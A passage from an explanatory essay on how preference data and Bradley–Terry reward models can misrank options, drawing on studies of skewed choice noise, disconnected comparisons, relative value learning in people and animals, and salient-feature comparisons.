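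They correct for this by giving less weight to answers that have close neighbours. They represent each answer as a point in space, using a language model's numerical encoding of the text. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer in the data, and a comparison of x with y counts in proportion to the product of their weights. For example, three answers at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the third is added at (0.9,1), the copy has a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight falls to 0.025. The other two weights change little, to 0.34 and 0.24.

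If a, b and c start with equal weights, this method divides c's weight between c and its copy. Comparisons of a with c and with the copy then together count as much as comparisons of a with b, and the scores return to 1.35 and 1.50. In the Paris demonstration, the weighted fit gave each topic roughly the same average score with and without the near-duplicates.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that the weights depend on the encoding and distance measure the developers choose. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose might be close together in the encoding, although one is dangerous. Reweighting also makes the ranking stable but not necessarily correct. It approximates the ranking that would result from comparing all possible answers equally often, and that ranking can still contain inversions.

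### Reward models with limited flexibility

The calculations so far give every option its own score. A reward model instead computes scores from features of the text, so changing the score of one answer changes the scores of others. The reward model can therefore be misspecified even if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove the same weighted-projection result for direct preference optimization, where the language model itself plays the part of the reward model. In their example, answers x, y and z have true utilities of 2, 3 and 1. The language model has a single adjustable number t, and its implied scores for the three answers are t, −t and 0. The best answer is y, so t should be negative. But x usually beats z, and a positive t fits those choices better. Setting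 the slope of the log-likelihood at t = 0 above zero shows that the fit makes t positive when

0.231 × n(x,z) > 0.381 × n(y,z) + 0.462 × n(x,y)

The fit ranks x above y once the pair x and z appears more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other two pairs, assuming those two appear equally often.

Limited flexibility can even reverse a unanimous preference. This cannot happen when every option has its own score and the data contain every annotator's choice on every pair. But Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that it can happen when the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the last step of many reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy explain why in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). Comparisons between answers with very different features have a large effect on the likelihood, so they largely determine the weights. A comparison between two nearly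 identical answers has almost no effect, so the weights that fit the other comparisons determine its predicted result. The fitted reward can therefore rank one of these two answers lower even if everyone prefers it.

Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the fitted ranking can still violate unanimous preferences with more flexible reward formulas, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some simple neural networks of any fixed width. They also proved that if annotators' preferences and the reward are both weighted sums of features, the fit respects unanimous preferences when the comparisons cover all directions of difference between answers evenly and all the differences are equally large. Developers can make the sizes equal by rescaling each difference before the fit. If the sizes vary, covering all directions evenly is not enough. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*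 (2026) instead looks for the smallest adjustments to individual answers' scores that make the ranking respect unanimous preferences.

### Options without a chain of comparisons

The data cannot determine the order of two options unless a chain of comparisons links them. If annotators compare a with b and c with d, but never a or b with c or d, adding 10 to the scores of both c and d does not change the predictions for the compared pairs. A program that penalises large scores will still produce a single ranking. It centres each group's scores on zero, so it can rank the better of two bad options above the worse of two good ones.

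Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between answers from two anonymous AI models, ranks the models with a Bradley–Terry fit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that the site's practice of retiring models can leave gaps in its comparisons. In a simulation with seven models of known strength, the fit recovered the correct ranking from a dense set of comparisons but misplaced four models when the comparisons split into disconnected groups.

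Weak links also reduce accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues measure the strength of the links by taking any two scoring functions f and g that the reward model could learn and calculating

average of [(f(x) − f(y)) − (g(x) − g(y))]² over the compared pairs / variance of f − g over the answers to be ranked

The smallest value of this ratio is the connectivity of the data. If it is near zero, two very different scoring functions make almost the same predictions for the compared pairs, so telling them apart takes a lot of data.

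They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on questions from one of these, UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10,000) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 78.4% |

The two datasets with low connectivity contain mainly comparisons about safety, while the test questions were more general. UltraFeedback gave better results than SHP despite its lower connectivity, probably because its reward model learned larger gaps between answers. Four datasets provide only weak evidence of a general relationship between connectivity and results.

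If the Bradley–Terry model is false, the few pairs that link groups of items can decide the order of whole groups. Annotators might find those pairs unusually hard, and more comparisons within the groups would not correct the resulting error.

### Checking the model with triangles

Developers can test the Bradley–Terry model on any three options if they have choices for all three pairs. Write L(x,y) for the log-odds of choosing x over y. Under the model, each of these is a difference between two scores, so going round the triangle gives

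L(a,b) + L(b,c) + L(c,a) = 0

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use this sum to measure how far the choices are from fitting any set of scores. If three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next two-thirds of the time, the sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.1. Dong and colleagues proved a lower limit on the remaining misfit that grows with the square of the sum.

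In the a, b, c example the sum is −0.5 + 1 − 2 = −1.5, so the model is false. Random variation can hide this in small samples. An estimated log-odds has variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)) for n choices with rate p, and the variance of the sum is the total for the three pairs. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the standard error of the sum is 0.43, and a sum of −1.5 would be very unlikely under the model. With 25 comparisons of each pair, the standard error is 0.87, and chance could plausibly explain the result.

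Many datasets contain no triangles to check, for example because annotators compare every recipe only with the current one, or because each chatbot answer appears in a single comparison. For such data, Pukdee and colleagues suggest looking at how developers produced the pairs. Choice rates fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly if the chosen and rejected answers to each question come from two independent sources. If someone made the chosen answer by editing the rejected one, the model may well be false.

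Researchers can form triangles by grouping answers by the chatbot that wrote them. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) did this with 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and compared the direct log-odds between two chatbots with the log-odds implied by their results against shared opponents. For unrelated chatbots, the direct log-odds rose by 0.99 for each unit of implied log-odds, almost exactly the 1 that the model predicts. The slope was 1.10 for chatbots from the same company, 1.23 for different sizes of one model and 1.28 for different versions of one model. For example, the larger Llama 3 model beat the smaller one in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, excluding ties, whereas their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

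The same pattern appeared with the rectangles of similar shape, where people found the larger one more reliably. Differences between voters could also contribute, and the votes are not enough to separate the two explanations. Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard. One likely reason is that only 185 of the 2,650 pairs in the main analysis were related, so the other pairs influenced the scores most.

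A failed triangle check therefore does not prove that the ranking contains an inversion. But if annotators have compared every pair and all the triangles add up to zero, one set of scores reproduces every choice rate. A fit that gives each option its own score then ranks every pair as the majority does in a direct comparison, so any inversion must come from a pair in which most people choose the worse option.

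## When even the majority choice in a direct comparison is wrong

People can choose the worse of two options most of the time if the noise in their choices is skewed, with frequent small pushes towards the worse option balancing rarer, larger pushes towards the better one. Suppose option y is better than option x by 1. In each choice, noise lowers y's apparent lead by 2 with probability 0.6 or raises it by 3 with probability 0.4. The noise averages zero, since 0.6 × 2 and 0.4 × 3 are both 1.2. But y seems worse than x by 1 in 60% of choices and better by 4 in the other 40%, so people choose x 60% of the time.

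A Bradley–Terry fit then scores x above y by 0.41. Because the direct comparisons themselves cause this inversion, collecting more of them only makes the wrong estimate more precise, whereas in the earlier example enough direct comparisons of a and b corrected the inversion.

One person choosing lunch could produce these numbers. On three days in five they are not very hungry and prefer soup (x) to stew (y) by 1. On the other two days they are hungry and prefer stew by 4. Eating stew every day would give them an average of 1 more unit of utility per day than eating soup every day, but they choose soup more often.

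### What choice rates can reveal

The same construction works for any choice rate. Suppose y is better than x by g, and p is any probability between 0 and 1. Pick a number δ larger than g and let the noise in y's lead be

−δ with probability p, or +δp/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p

The noise averages zero, and people choose x with probability p. The example above has p = 0.6 and δ = 2. If p is 0.99 instead, the noise is −2 in 99% of choices and +198 in the other 1%, and people choose the worse option 99% of the time. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) uses two-valued noise of this kind to show that mean-zero noise is compatible with any choice rate.

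*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) states the general result, which it describes as well known to specialists but rarely spelled out. If a researcher assumes only that the noise averages zero, choice rates cannot identify which of two options has the higher utility. Identifying the order requires a further assumption about the noise or more data, such as how long each choice took. Passing the triangle check does not rule out a reversed order, because skewed noise could produce choice rates that fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly while the true order is the reverse of the fitted one.

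This problem does not arise in direct comparisons if the noise is symmetric. Symmetric noise is positive half the time, and y wins in all of those cases. Since y starts with a lead of 1, it also wins when the noise is between −1 and 0, so people choose y more than half the time. This argument requires only that the noise have a median of zero, a condition the x and y example fails because its median is −2.

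Stronger assumptions allow more conclusions:

| Assumption about the noise | What choice rates reveal |
|---|---|
| It averages zero | Nothing about the order |
| It is also symmetric | The order of any two options that people compared directly, and whatever follows by transitivity |
| It also has the same distribution for every pair | The order of two options that people compared only with a common third one |
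| That distribution is logistic with a known scale | The sizes of the gaps, and so the choice rates for new pairs |

Pairs that differ in difficulty violate the assumption in the third row, but they can still satisfy the one in the second.

### Where skew comes from

Skewed noise in the individual options can mislead the majority only if it affects the two options differently. If the noise in each option is drawn independently from the same distribution, the difference between them is symmetric, because either option is equally likely to get the larger disturbance. For example, the Gumbel disturbances behind the Bradley–Terry model are skewed, but their difference follows the symmetric logistic distribution. When one option is a gamble and the other a sure payment, the noise may affect them differently, and the difference can then be skewed.

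Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example in which a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of 20. The utility of an amount m is m^α. When α is 1, the person cares only about the average payout, and lower values mean more aversion to risk. Suppose α varies from moment to moment, with every value between 0.4 and 1.4 equally likely. The lottery's expected utility minus the sure payment's utility is 20^(α − 1) − 1. This difference is negative whenever α is below 1, so the person chooses the sure payment 60% of the time. But the difference ranges from −0.83 to 2.31 and averages +0.05, so the lottery has the higher average utility.

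This average depends on the scale of the utilities. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (Keffert and Schweizer, 2024) points out that multiplying all utilities at a given level of risk aversion by a positive number leaves the preferences at that level unchanged. Setting the utility of 20 to 1 at every α leaves the person's choices unchanged, but the average then favours the sure payment by 0.05. The majority choice is therefore wrong only if m^α measures the strength of preferences in the same units at every α.

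### Fluctuating risk attitudes

*Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2017) combines fluctuations in α with response noise, meaning errors in the final choice. In its main example, a person chooses between a sure $5 and a 50% chance of $10. The person's α again varies between 0.4 and 1.4 and averages 0.9. At that average, they prefer the $5. At each moment, the probability that they choose the gamble is the logistic function of the gamble's utility minus the utility of the $5.

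| Source of noise | Share choosing the gamble |
|---|---|
| Response noise only, with α fixed at 0.9 | 43% |
| Fluctuating α only | 40% |
| Both | 53% |

The gamble wins a majority only when both kinds of noise are present, because response noise reverses many of the cautious choices but few of the bold ones. At the lowest α, the gamble trails by only 0.65, so the person still picks it 34% of the time. At the highest α, it leads by 3.04, so they pick it 95% of the time. With both kinds of noise, the gamble wins a majority for any average α between 0.87 and 1. Someone whose preferences on average maximise expected value therefore appears to seek risk.

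Noise in how people weigh probabilities can make the same person appear both risk-seeking and risk-averse. In another simulation, a simulated person who on average maximised expected value usually chose a 1% chance of $10 over a sure $0.10, but a sure $9.90 over a 99% chance of $10. Psychologists usually attribute this pattern to people giving too much weight to small probabilities.

The problem also affects choices about delay. Suppose each day of waiting multiplies the value a person places on money by a factor that varies between 0.5 and 1 and averages 0.75. At the average factor, the person prefers $5 to $10 a week later, whether the $5 comes today or in three months. In the simulation, they chose the $5 79% of the time when it came today but only 48% of the time when it came in three months. Money three months away is worth almost nothing to them except in their most patient moments,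 when they prefer the $10. Otherwise, they choose almost at random.

Bhatia and Loomes also fitted a standard model, with only response noise, to simulated choices between many pairs of gambles. The model classified simulated people with an average α of 1, 1.1 or 1.2 as risk-averse, although they were risk-neutral or risk-seeking. It also underestimated the risk aversion of very risk-averse people. A model with both kinds of noise recovered the right values. The simulations show that such distortions can happen, but Bhatia and Loomes say it is hard to know how large they are in real data.

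Whether the 53% majority for the gamble is wrong depends on what counts as the true preference. Bhatia and Loomes use the preference at the person's average α, which favours the $5. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use average utility, which favours the gamble by 0.18 in this example. The two standards also give different answers for the 1-in-20 lottery. The person usually chooses the sure payment, which the average α favours, but average utility favours the lottery. In each paper's example, the majority choice is therefore wrong by that paper's standard and right by the other's. Average utility is the natural standard for a system that must pick one option for all of a person's moods, as long as utilities in different moods are comparable.

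### When more risk-averse people choose the gamble more often

With symmetric noise, the majority choice between two gambles is correct, but the choice rate can give a misleading estimate of how much a person dislikes risk. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) showed that in common models of risk and delay, the probability of choosing the riskier or more delayed option does not always fall as aversion to risk or delay rises.

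Apesteguia and Ballester's 2015 working paper of the same title gives the example of a sure $5 against a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. The utility of m dollars is m^(1−ω)/(1−ω), where a higher ω means more risk aversion. With logistic noise of scale 1, the choice rates are as follows:

| Risk aversion (ω) | Preferred option | Share choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|
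| 0 | Gamble | 87% |
| 0.19 | Indifferent | 50% |
| 0.32 | $5 | 33% |
| 0.75 | $5 | 22% |
| 2 | $5 | 33% |
| 5 | $5 | 44% |

When ω is above 0.75, people who are more risk-averse choose the gamble more often. The formula brings the utilities of $1, $5 and $60 closer together as ω grows, but the noise stays the same size, so choices become more random.

A choice rate of 33% therefore fits both ω = 0.32 and ω = 2, and confusing the two can reverse the estimated preference order in other choices. A person with ω = 2 values a coin flip between $1 and $10 at $1.82, so they prefer a sure $3. If their ω were estimated as 0.32, the coin flip would be valued at $4.77 and wrongly ranked above the $3.

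Apesteguia and Ballester proved that under the two most common utility formulas, this problem arises for every pair in which one gamble is riskier and neither is better for everyone. In data from 253 people, the standard model estimated an average ω of 0.66. A model that adds the noise to the risk attitude, so the probability of choosing the riskier gamble always falls with risk aversion, estimated 0.75. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, respectively. Apesteguia and Ballester also proved a similar result for delayed payments. There the two models gave nearly identical estimates (0.27 and 0.26), because the problem mainly affects choices about very distant payments.

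Keffert and Schweizer reply that the criticism goes partly too far, because a preference for the safer gamble sometimes weakens as risk aversion grows. Suppose two gambles have the same worst outcome, but one has slightly more variable good outcomes. A moderately risk-averse person prefers the steadier gamble. An extremely risk-averse person cares almost only about the worst outcome, so is nearly indifferent between the two. This defence does not cover the $5 example, where the sure payment is far better than the gamble's worst outcome.

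They also found that much of the distortion disappears if the model estimates a separate noise scale for each person. In data from the same experiment that Apesteguia and Ballester used, a single noise scale for everyone squeezed the estimates of risk aversion into a narrow range. Individual noise scales gave estimates mostly in line with those of other models.

### Evidence that noise is roughly symmetric

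When researchers know the right answer, most people usually choose it. In the phone-plan problems described earlier, participants chose the more expensive plan only about a third of the time, even when the trade-offs were hardest.

Duffy and Smith (2023), in *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, studied the noise more closely by paying people according to the length of the line they chose. They collected 14,280 choices between two lines from 119 people. The share choosing the right-hand line rose smoothly as its length advantage grew, close to a logistic curve apart from a slight bias towards the left. Logistic noise fitted better than normal noise in 17 of 18 versions of the analysis, but both are symmetric, so this comparison does not test for skew. The choices also satisfied strong transitivity in 54 of 56 sets of three lines, the typical result when Duffy and Smith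 simulated the experiment with standard noise. However, line length is a favourable case for symmetry because the two options differ in only one respect and people's tastes play no part.

O'Donoghue and colleagues tested whether noise is symmetric for gambles by comparing people's choices with their valuations, such as the sure amount they consider as good as a gamble. If each person has stable preferences and symmetric noise, the share choosing the safer option and the share whose valuations favour it can differ by at most 50 percentage points. They could reject this limit in only 3% of 323 earlier experiments and in none of 424 newer ones. But a gap above 50 points would be extreme, so many kinds of skewed noise would also pass the test.

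The newer experiments allow a more informative comparison because they recorded each participant's valuation. If noise and preferences are both symmetric and unrelated to each other, most people should choose a sure payment over a gamble when the payment exceeds the gamble's average valuation. O'Donoghue and colleagues grouped 68,448 choices, including some between two gambles, by how far the value on offer was above or below the average valuation. In 38 of the 40 groups, the majority chose as predicted. Overall, people chose the safer option 65% of the time when the value was above the average and 36% when it was below.

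However, the median valuation was $2.77 above the mean. This asymmetry could reflect skewed noise, a skewed distribution of preferences, or both.

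## When people value an option by what they learned it beside

Even if the noise in people's choices is symmetric, most people can choose the worse of two options when they learned the value of each by experience, beside different alternatives. Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017), in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, give the example of someone who usually eats in restaurants that serve only poor and medium wine. They may come to prefer the medium wine to an excellent one that they have drunk only alongside other excellent wines.

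### Absolute and relative learning

Psychologists model this kind of learning as an estimate that moves a little towards each new result. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two symbols, x and y, and sees each time whether each symbol paid a reward (1) or nothing (0). An absolute learner keeps an estimate Q for each symbol and updates both after every round:

Q(x) ← Q(x) + α × (r(x) − Q(x))

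Q(y) ← Q(y) + α × (r(y) − Q(y))

A relative learner keeps only one estimate, D, of how much better x is than y:

D ← D + α × (r(x) − r(y) − D)

Here r(x) and r(y) are the rewards, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each result moves the estimates. Suppose α is 0.1 and every estimate starts at 0. If x gives a reward of 1 and y gives 0, Q(x) and D both rise to 0.1. If both symbols give 1 in the next round, Q(x) rises to 0.19 and Q(y) to 0.1, while D falls to 0.09 because the two rewards were equal.

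D always equals Q(x) − Q(y), so the two models predict the same choices when x is offered with y. Their predictions differ when x is offered with a symbol from another pair. An absolute learner then compares the two symbols' chances of paying, whereas a relative learner compares how much better or worse each symbol was than its original partner, so x has a value of D and y has a value of −D.

### The A–C reversal

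Klein and colleagues tested the two models in three experiments, with 30, 24 and 21 participants. Participants chose between abstract symbols and earned three cents whenever the symbol they chose paid a reward. They first learned two pairs of symbols and then, without warning, chose between symbols from different pairs. The researchers looked at the first choice in each new pair, before participants could learn from its results.

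| Experiment | Chances of paying, first pair | Chances of paying, second pair | New choice | Absolute learner | Relative learner | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.7 or 0.5 (the better of each pair) | Prefers 0.7 | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| 1 and 2 | 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.7 or 0.7 | Indifferent | Prefers the one learned beside 0.2 | Preferred the one learned beside 0.2 |
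| 3 | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.6 or 0.8 | Prefers 0.8 | Prefers 0.6 | Preferred 0.6 |

Confusion about the sudden change could explain the indifference in the first row, but it would not explain why people preferred one of two symbols that had paid equally often.

In the third experiment, option A gave a reward with probability 0.6 and its partner B with probability 0.1. Option C gave a reward with probability 0.8 and its partner D with probability 0.7. Participants had 40 rounds with each pair and repeated the whole procedure with new symbols until they had completed eight blocks. A gave a reward without B in 54% of rounds and B without A in 4%, so A's average lead over B was 0.5. C gave a reward without D in 24% of rounds and D without C in 14%, so C's average lead over D was only 0.1. A relative learner therefore prefers A to C. Participants also preferred A when they first chose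 between A and C, although C gave a reward a third more often.

Klein and colleagues also scanned participants' brains in the second experiment. Activity in the striatum, a region involved in learning from rewards, followed the errors a relative learner would use to update D. They found no region whose activity matched the updates an absolute learner would make for both options, though they note such signals might be too brief for the scanner to detect.

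### What a reward model would conclude

Suppose that a relative learner's choices follow the logistic formula with a rationality parameter of 3. With unlimited choices between all four options, a Bradley–Terry fit gives these scores:

| Option | Chance of paying | Relative value | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| D | 0.7 | −0.1 | 1.2 |

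The fit ranks A first, but the order by payoff is C, D, A, B. It predicts that people choose A over C 77% of the time and A over D 86% of the time. (Klein and colleagues did not test A against D.)

Collecting more data or changing the mix of pairs does not correct this ranking, because the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with relative values in place of payoffs. The choices would also pass the triangle check.

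If the data contain only the two original pairs, a fit that centres each unconnected pair on zero again puts A above C. This would happen even if the annotators were absolute learners, because they too would choose A over B more reliably than C over D.

### Stakes and reference points

The same kind of inversion appears when options differ in the amount of money at stake. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, taught 60 people four pairs of symbols. In one pair they could win €1, in another 10 cents, and in the other two they could lose the same amounts. One symbol in each pair gave the better result 75% of the time and the other 25%. Participants then chose between all combinations of the eight symbols, without seeing the results.

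The better symbol in the 10-cent pair was worth 7.5 cents on average, and the worse symbol in the €1 pair was worth 25 cents. Across all their comparisons, participants chose the 7.5-cent symbol 71% of the time and the 25-cent symbol only 41% of the time. They also chose the better symbol from one pair, which lost 2.5 cents on average, more often than the worse symbol from another, which gained 2.5 cents (56% compared with 42%). In both cases, participants also preferred the lower-value symbol when they chose directly between the two.

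Bavard and colleagues explain these choices by two adjustments. People judge a result against a reference point, so avoiding a loss counts as a success in a pair where losses are common. They also adapt to the range of results in the pair, so winning 10 cents counts for as much where 10 cents is the most they can win as €1 does where they can win €1. If people made both adjustments fully, the better result in every pair would count as 1 and the worse result as 0. Participants' choices fitted a mixture best:

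value of a result = ω × (1 or 0) + (1 − ω) × (amount in euros)

The average weight ω was about 0.5. With this weight, a 10-cent win has a value of 0.55, so the 7.5-cent symbol has a value of 0.75 × 0.55, or 0.41. The 25-cent symbol has a value of 0.25. The model ranks these two symbols in the wrong order for any ω above 0.26.

Range adaptation explains why people learn nearly as well when the stakes are small, but it does not explain the A–C reversal by itself, because the stakes were the same in both of those pairs. Participants with a higher ω chose better in the 10-cent pairs but did worse in the final test, where they compared symbols across pairs. The average ω was 0.58 in the group that sometimes saw what the rejected symbol would have paid and 0.34 in the group that never did.

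### The same choices learned and described

Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, ran a similar experiment with 561 people in 11 countries, including Japan, Iran, Morocco and the United States. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Some pairs of symbols gave 10 points or nothing, and others gave 1 point or nothing. After learning these pairs, participants chose between symbols from different pairs. They then chose between the same options again, with the chances and points printed on the screen.

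| Better option | Worse option | Chose the better option after learning | Chose the better option from a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of 10 | 25% chance of 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 75% chance of 10 | 75% chance of 1 | 56% | 90% |
| 25% chance of 10 | 75% chance of 1 | 33% | 60% |

In the last row, the 25% chance of 10 points is worth 2.5 points on average and the 75% chance of 1 point is worth 0.75, but the less valuable option had been the better one in its original pair. A Bradley–Terry fit to the learned choices would reverse the true order, ranking the less valuable option higher by 0.7, whereas a fit to the described choices would rank it lower by 0.4. Dislike of risk does not explain why participants avoided the 25% chance of 10 points after learning, because most of them took it when they could read the numbers.

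In every country, participants chose the better option in the last row less than half the time after learning. Their choices between described options varied more across countries. The 2023 preprint called the effect a "hardcoded feature of human cognition". *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries* (Anllo, Bavard and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, says only that the effect was consistently present across countries. The more cautious wording suits the evidence better, since the participants were mostly young adults (average age 24).

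### Repeated choices as a rival explanation

Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, propose that people learn the payoffs correctly but also tend to repeat choices they have often made. A is much better than B, while C is only slightly better than D, so people probably choose A more often than C while they are learning. In this model, each option has a habit strength H as well as an estimated payoff Q. After every choice, H changes as follows:

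chosen option: H ← H + η × (1 − H)

rejected option: H ← H + η × (0 − H)

The rate η sets how quickly habits form, and the probability of choosing an option depends on Q + H. Over many rounds, H settles near the share of rounds in which the person chose that option. C's payoff is 0.2 higher than A's, so the model predicts the A–C reversal only if A's share in its pair was more than 20 percentage points higher than C's share in its own pair, for example 95% for A and 65% for C.

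Wagner and colleagues compared this repetition model with several others on 15 datasets, nine of them new, with about 350 people in the new datasets and 350 in the old ones. It fitted best in 12. In one new experiment, two symbols each paid 70% of the time, one beside a 50% symbol and the other beside a 40% symbol. A relative learner would prefer the one beside the 40% symbol, because its lead was larger. But participants saw the 70/50 pair 50 times and the 70/40 pair 30 times, and 71% preferred the 70% symbol from the pair they had seen more often. In similar experiments where both pairs appeared equally often, 73% preferred the symbol with the larger lead.

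This result is hard to explain by relative learning alone. The extra rounds also gave participants more information about one of the symbols, so they may have preferred it because they were more certain of its value. In most of the new experiments where options paid a fixed reward or nothing, participants' ratings did vary less for symbols they had chosen more often.

Klein and colleagues also considered repetition, but in their first two experiments they found no significant relationship between how often participants had chosen a symbol while learning and whether they preferred it later. With 30 and 24 participants, this check could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it did not cover the third experiment, which produced the A–C reversal. Wagner and colleagues found that the relationship became reliable mainly when they pooled Klein's data with other datasets. Their repetition model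 also fitted Klein's second and third experiments better than the relative model did. For the third experiment, though, their payoff table lists 0.8 and 0.6 for both pairs, which does not match the original paper, so it is unclear how much we can infer about the reversal from that comparison.

Repetition does not explain all the evidence. In *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning*, Barakchian, Vahabie and Nili Ahmadabadi (2022) tested two options that each paid 64 points on average. Participants learned one beside a 54-point option and the other beside a 44-point option. The first time they chose between the two, about 65% preferred the one learned beside the 44-point option. This preference remained significant after the researchers controlled for how often participants had chosen each option. It was weaker, and no longer significant, across all four times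 that participants made this choice.

### Starlings and bumblebees

Starlings show a similar preference even when they have no earlier choices to repeat. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* (Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro, 2022) reviews experiments in which birds learned how long they had to wait for food after responding to different signals. In one setting the waits were 5 and 10 seconds, and in another they were 10 and 20 seconds. The birds encountered the signals one at a time. When they later chose between the two 10-second signals, they preferred the one from the slower setting, where 10 seconds had been the shorter wait.

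Other starlings learned waits of 14 and 28 seconds in the slower setting. These birds were indifferent between the 14-second signal and the 10-second signal from the faster setting, although they preferred the 10-second signal when they encountered both in the same setting. Starlings therefore seem to combine relative and absolute value, much as people do in Bavard's mixture.

Bumblebees may remember only which option was better. Solvi, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Bumblebees retrieve only the ordinal ranking of foraging options*, trained 40 bees on flowers with 45% and 30% sugar and, separately, on flowers with 15% and 10% sugar. The bees later preferred the 15% flowers to the 30% flowers. In another experiment, bees learned 45% beside 30% and, separately, 30% beside 5%. They then showed no preference between the 45% flowers and the 30% flowers they had learned beside 5%. Bees that remembered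 how much the sugar differed within each pair would have preferred the flowers learned beside 5%. When bees could fly between two such pairs within minutes, they preferred the sweetest flower, so the error depends on keeping the pairs apart during training.

### Wrong belief or real preference

Someone who chooses A over C might wrongly believe that A pays more often, or might know the payoffs and like A more anyway, perhaps because A's successes were more satisfying beside a poor alternative. If the choice comes from a wrong belief, a reward model that ranks A first has reversed the person's preference. If the person does like A more, the ranking correctly reflects what they like, even though C pays them more.

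The evidence on beliefs is mixed. Barakchian and colleagues asked participants to estimate each option's average payoff. The estimates for the two 64-point options did not differ significantly, even though participants' choices did. In Wagner and colleagues' experiments, participants who chose one of two equally good options more often also tended to rate it higher (correlation about 0.43). The starlings knew the waiting times accurately, since their pecking peaked at 10 seconds for both 10-second signals, but they still preferred one.

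In the human experiments, it is still reasonable to call the choice of A a mistake, because the symbols had no use except to earn points or money, and participants knew this. Most people in the 11 countries chose the higher-paying option once they could read what it paid, which supports this view. For wine or music, however, enjoyment is what matters, so a preference formed by contrast could be genuine.

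### How quickly experience corrects the error

In Klein's experiments, participants continued to see results after the pairs changed. The preference between equally good symbols took up to ten rounds to fade, and in the second experiment a slight preference remained in the second half of the test. The ranking learned by a reward model trained on these choices would depend on how many of them came early. Suppose people choose A over C 70% of the time in their first ten choices and 30% after that. A Bradley–Terry fit would rank A above C until each person had made 20 choices.

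People can make this correction only if they see the results of their choices. Participants in the studies by Bavard and Anlló saw no results during the final test, so they had no chance to notice the error. An annotator who labels an answer and moves on to the next task usually doesn't see results either.

### From learned gambles to written answers

Direct evidence that relative learning affects judgments of written answers is lacking, because the human experiments used symbols whose payoffs participants had to remember. An annotator who compares two answers can read both, so the task is closer to choosing between described lotteries, where the majority preferred the better option. However, reading an answer does not always reveal its value in the way that a printed payoff does. Kacelnik and colleagues also expect people to reason about the properties of options that they know from a description,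 whereas animals seem to rely on values they formed earlier. (Options visible at the moment of choice can have effects of their own, which do not depend on learning.)

Relative learning is more likely to matter when people judge something by how well it has worked for them. For example, someone who used a coding assistant alongside a poor one may remember the better one as more impressive than it was. The same could happen with recommended restaurants or with medical advice whose results appear weeks later.

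Language models that supply preference labels may have related biases. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* notes that people sometimes prefer an option that usually gives the better result over one with a higher average payoff. Language models did the same in one of the study's five learning tasks.

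## Preferences that change with the options shown and the way of asking

Even when people can read both options as they choose, and so do not have to remember what each is worth, the options shown can affect which features influence their choice. Someone comparing two flats with similar rents may decide by the kitchen, but may hardly think about it if one flat costs twice as much as the other. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, model people as comparing two options on the few features that differ most and ignoring the rest.

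### Comparing options on the feature that differs most

Suppose that three features matter equally to a person, so that the utility of an option is the sum of its points on all three:

a = (3, 0, 0), with a total of 3

b = (0, 2, 2), with a total of 4

Option a scores 3 points higher than b on the first feature, but b scores 2 points higher on each of the other two, so b is better by 1 point overall. Someone who looks only at the feature that differs most still prefers a. In Bower and Balzano's model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal its total lead on the features that people look at. People who look only at the first feature therefore choose a 95% of the time (log-odds of 3). If they looked at all three, they would choose b 73% of the time (log-odds of 1).

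A Bradley–Terry model fit to these choices ranks a and b in the wrong order. More comparisons of the two would not correct this, because most people choose the wrong option, favoring one large advantage over two smaller ones that add up to more. The same inversion occurs when people consider all the features but give the first more than 4/3 times the weight of each of the others. Similarly, people could choose a chatbot answer with a brilliant opening over one that is slightly clearer and more accurate throughout.

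Adding a third option can produce a cycle. Let c = (1, 2.5, 0), with a total of 3.5, and suppose that people still see only two options at a time:

| Pair | Feature that differs most | Option people prefer | Share choosing it | Option with the higher total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
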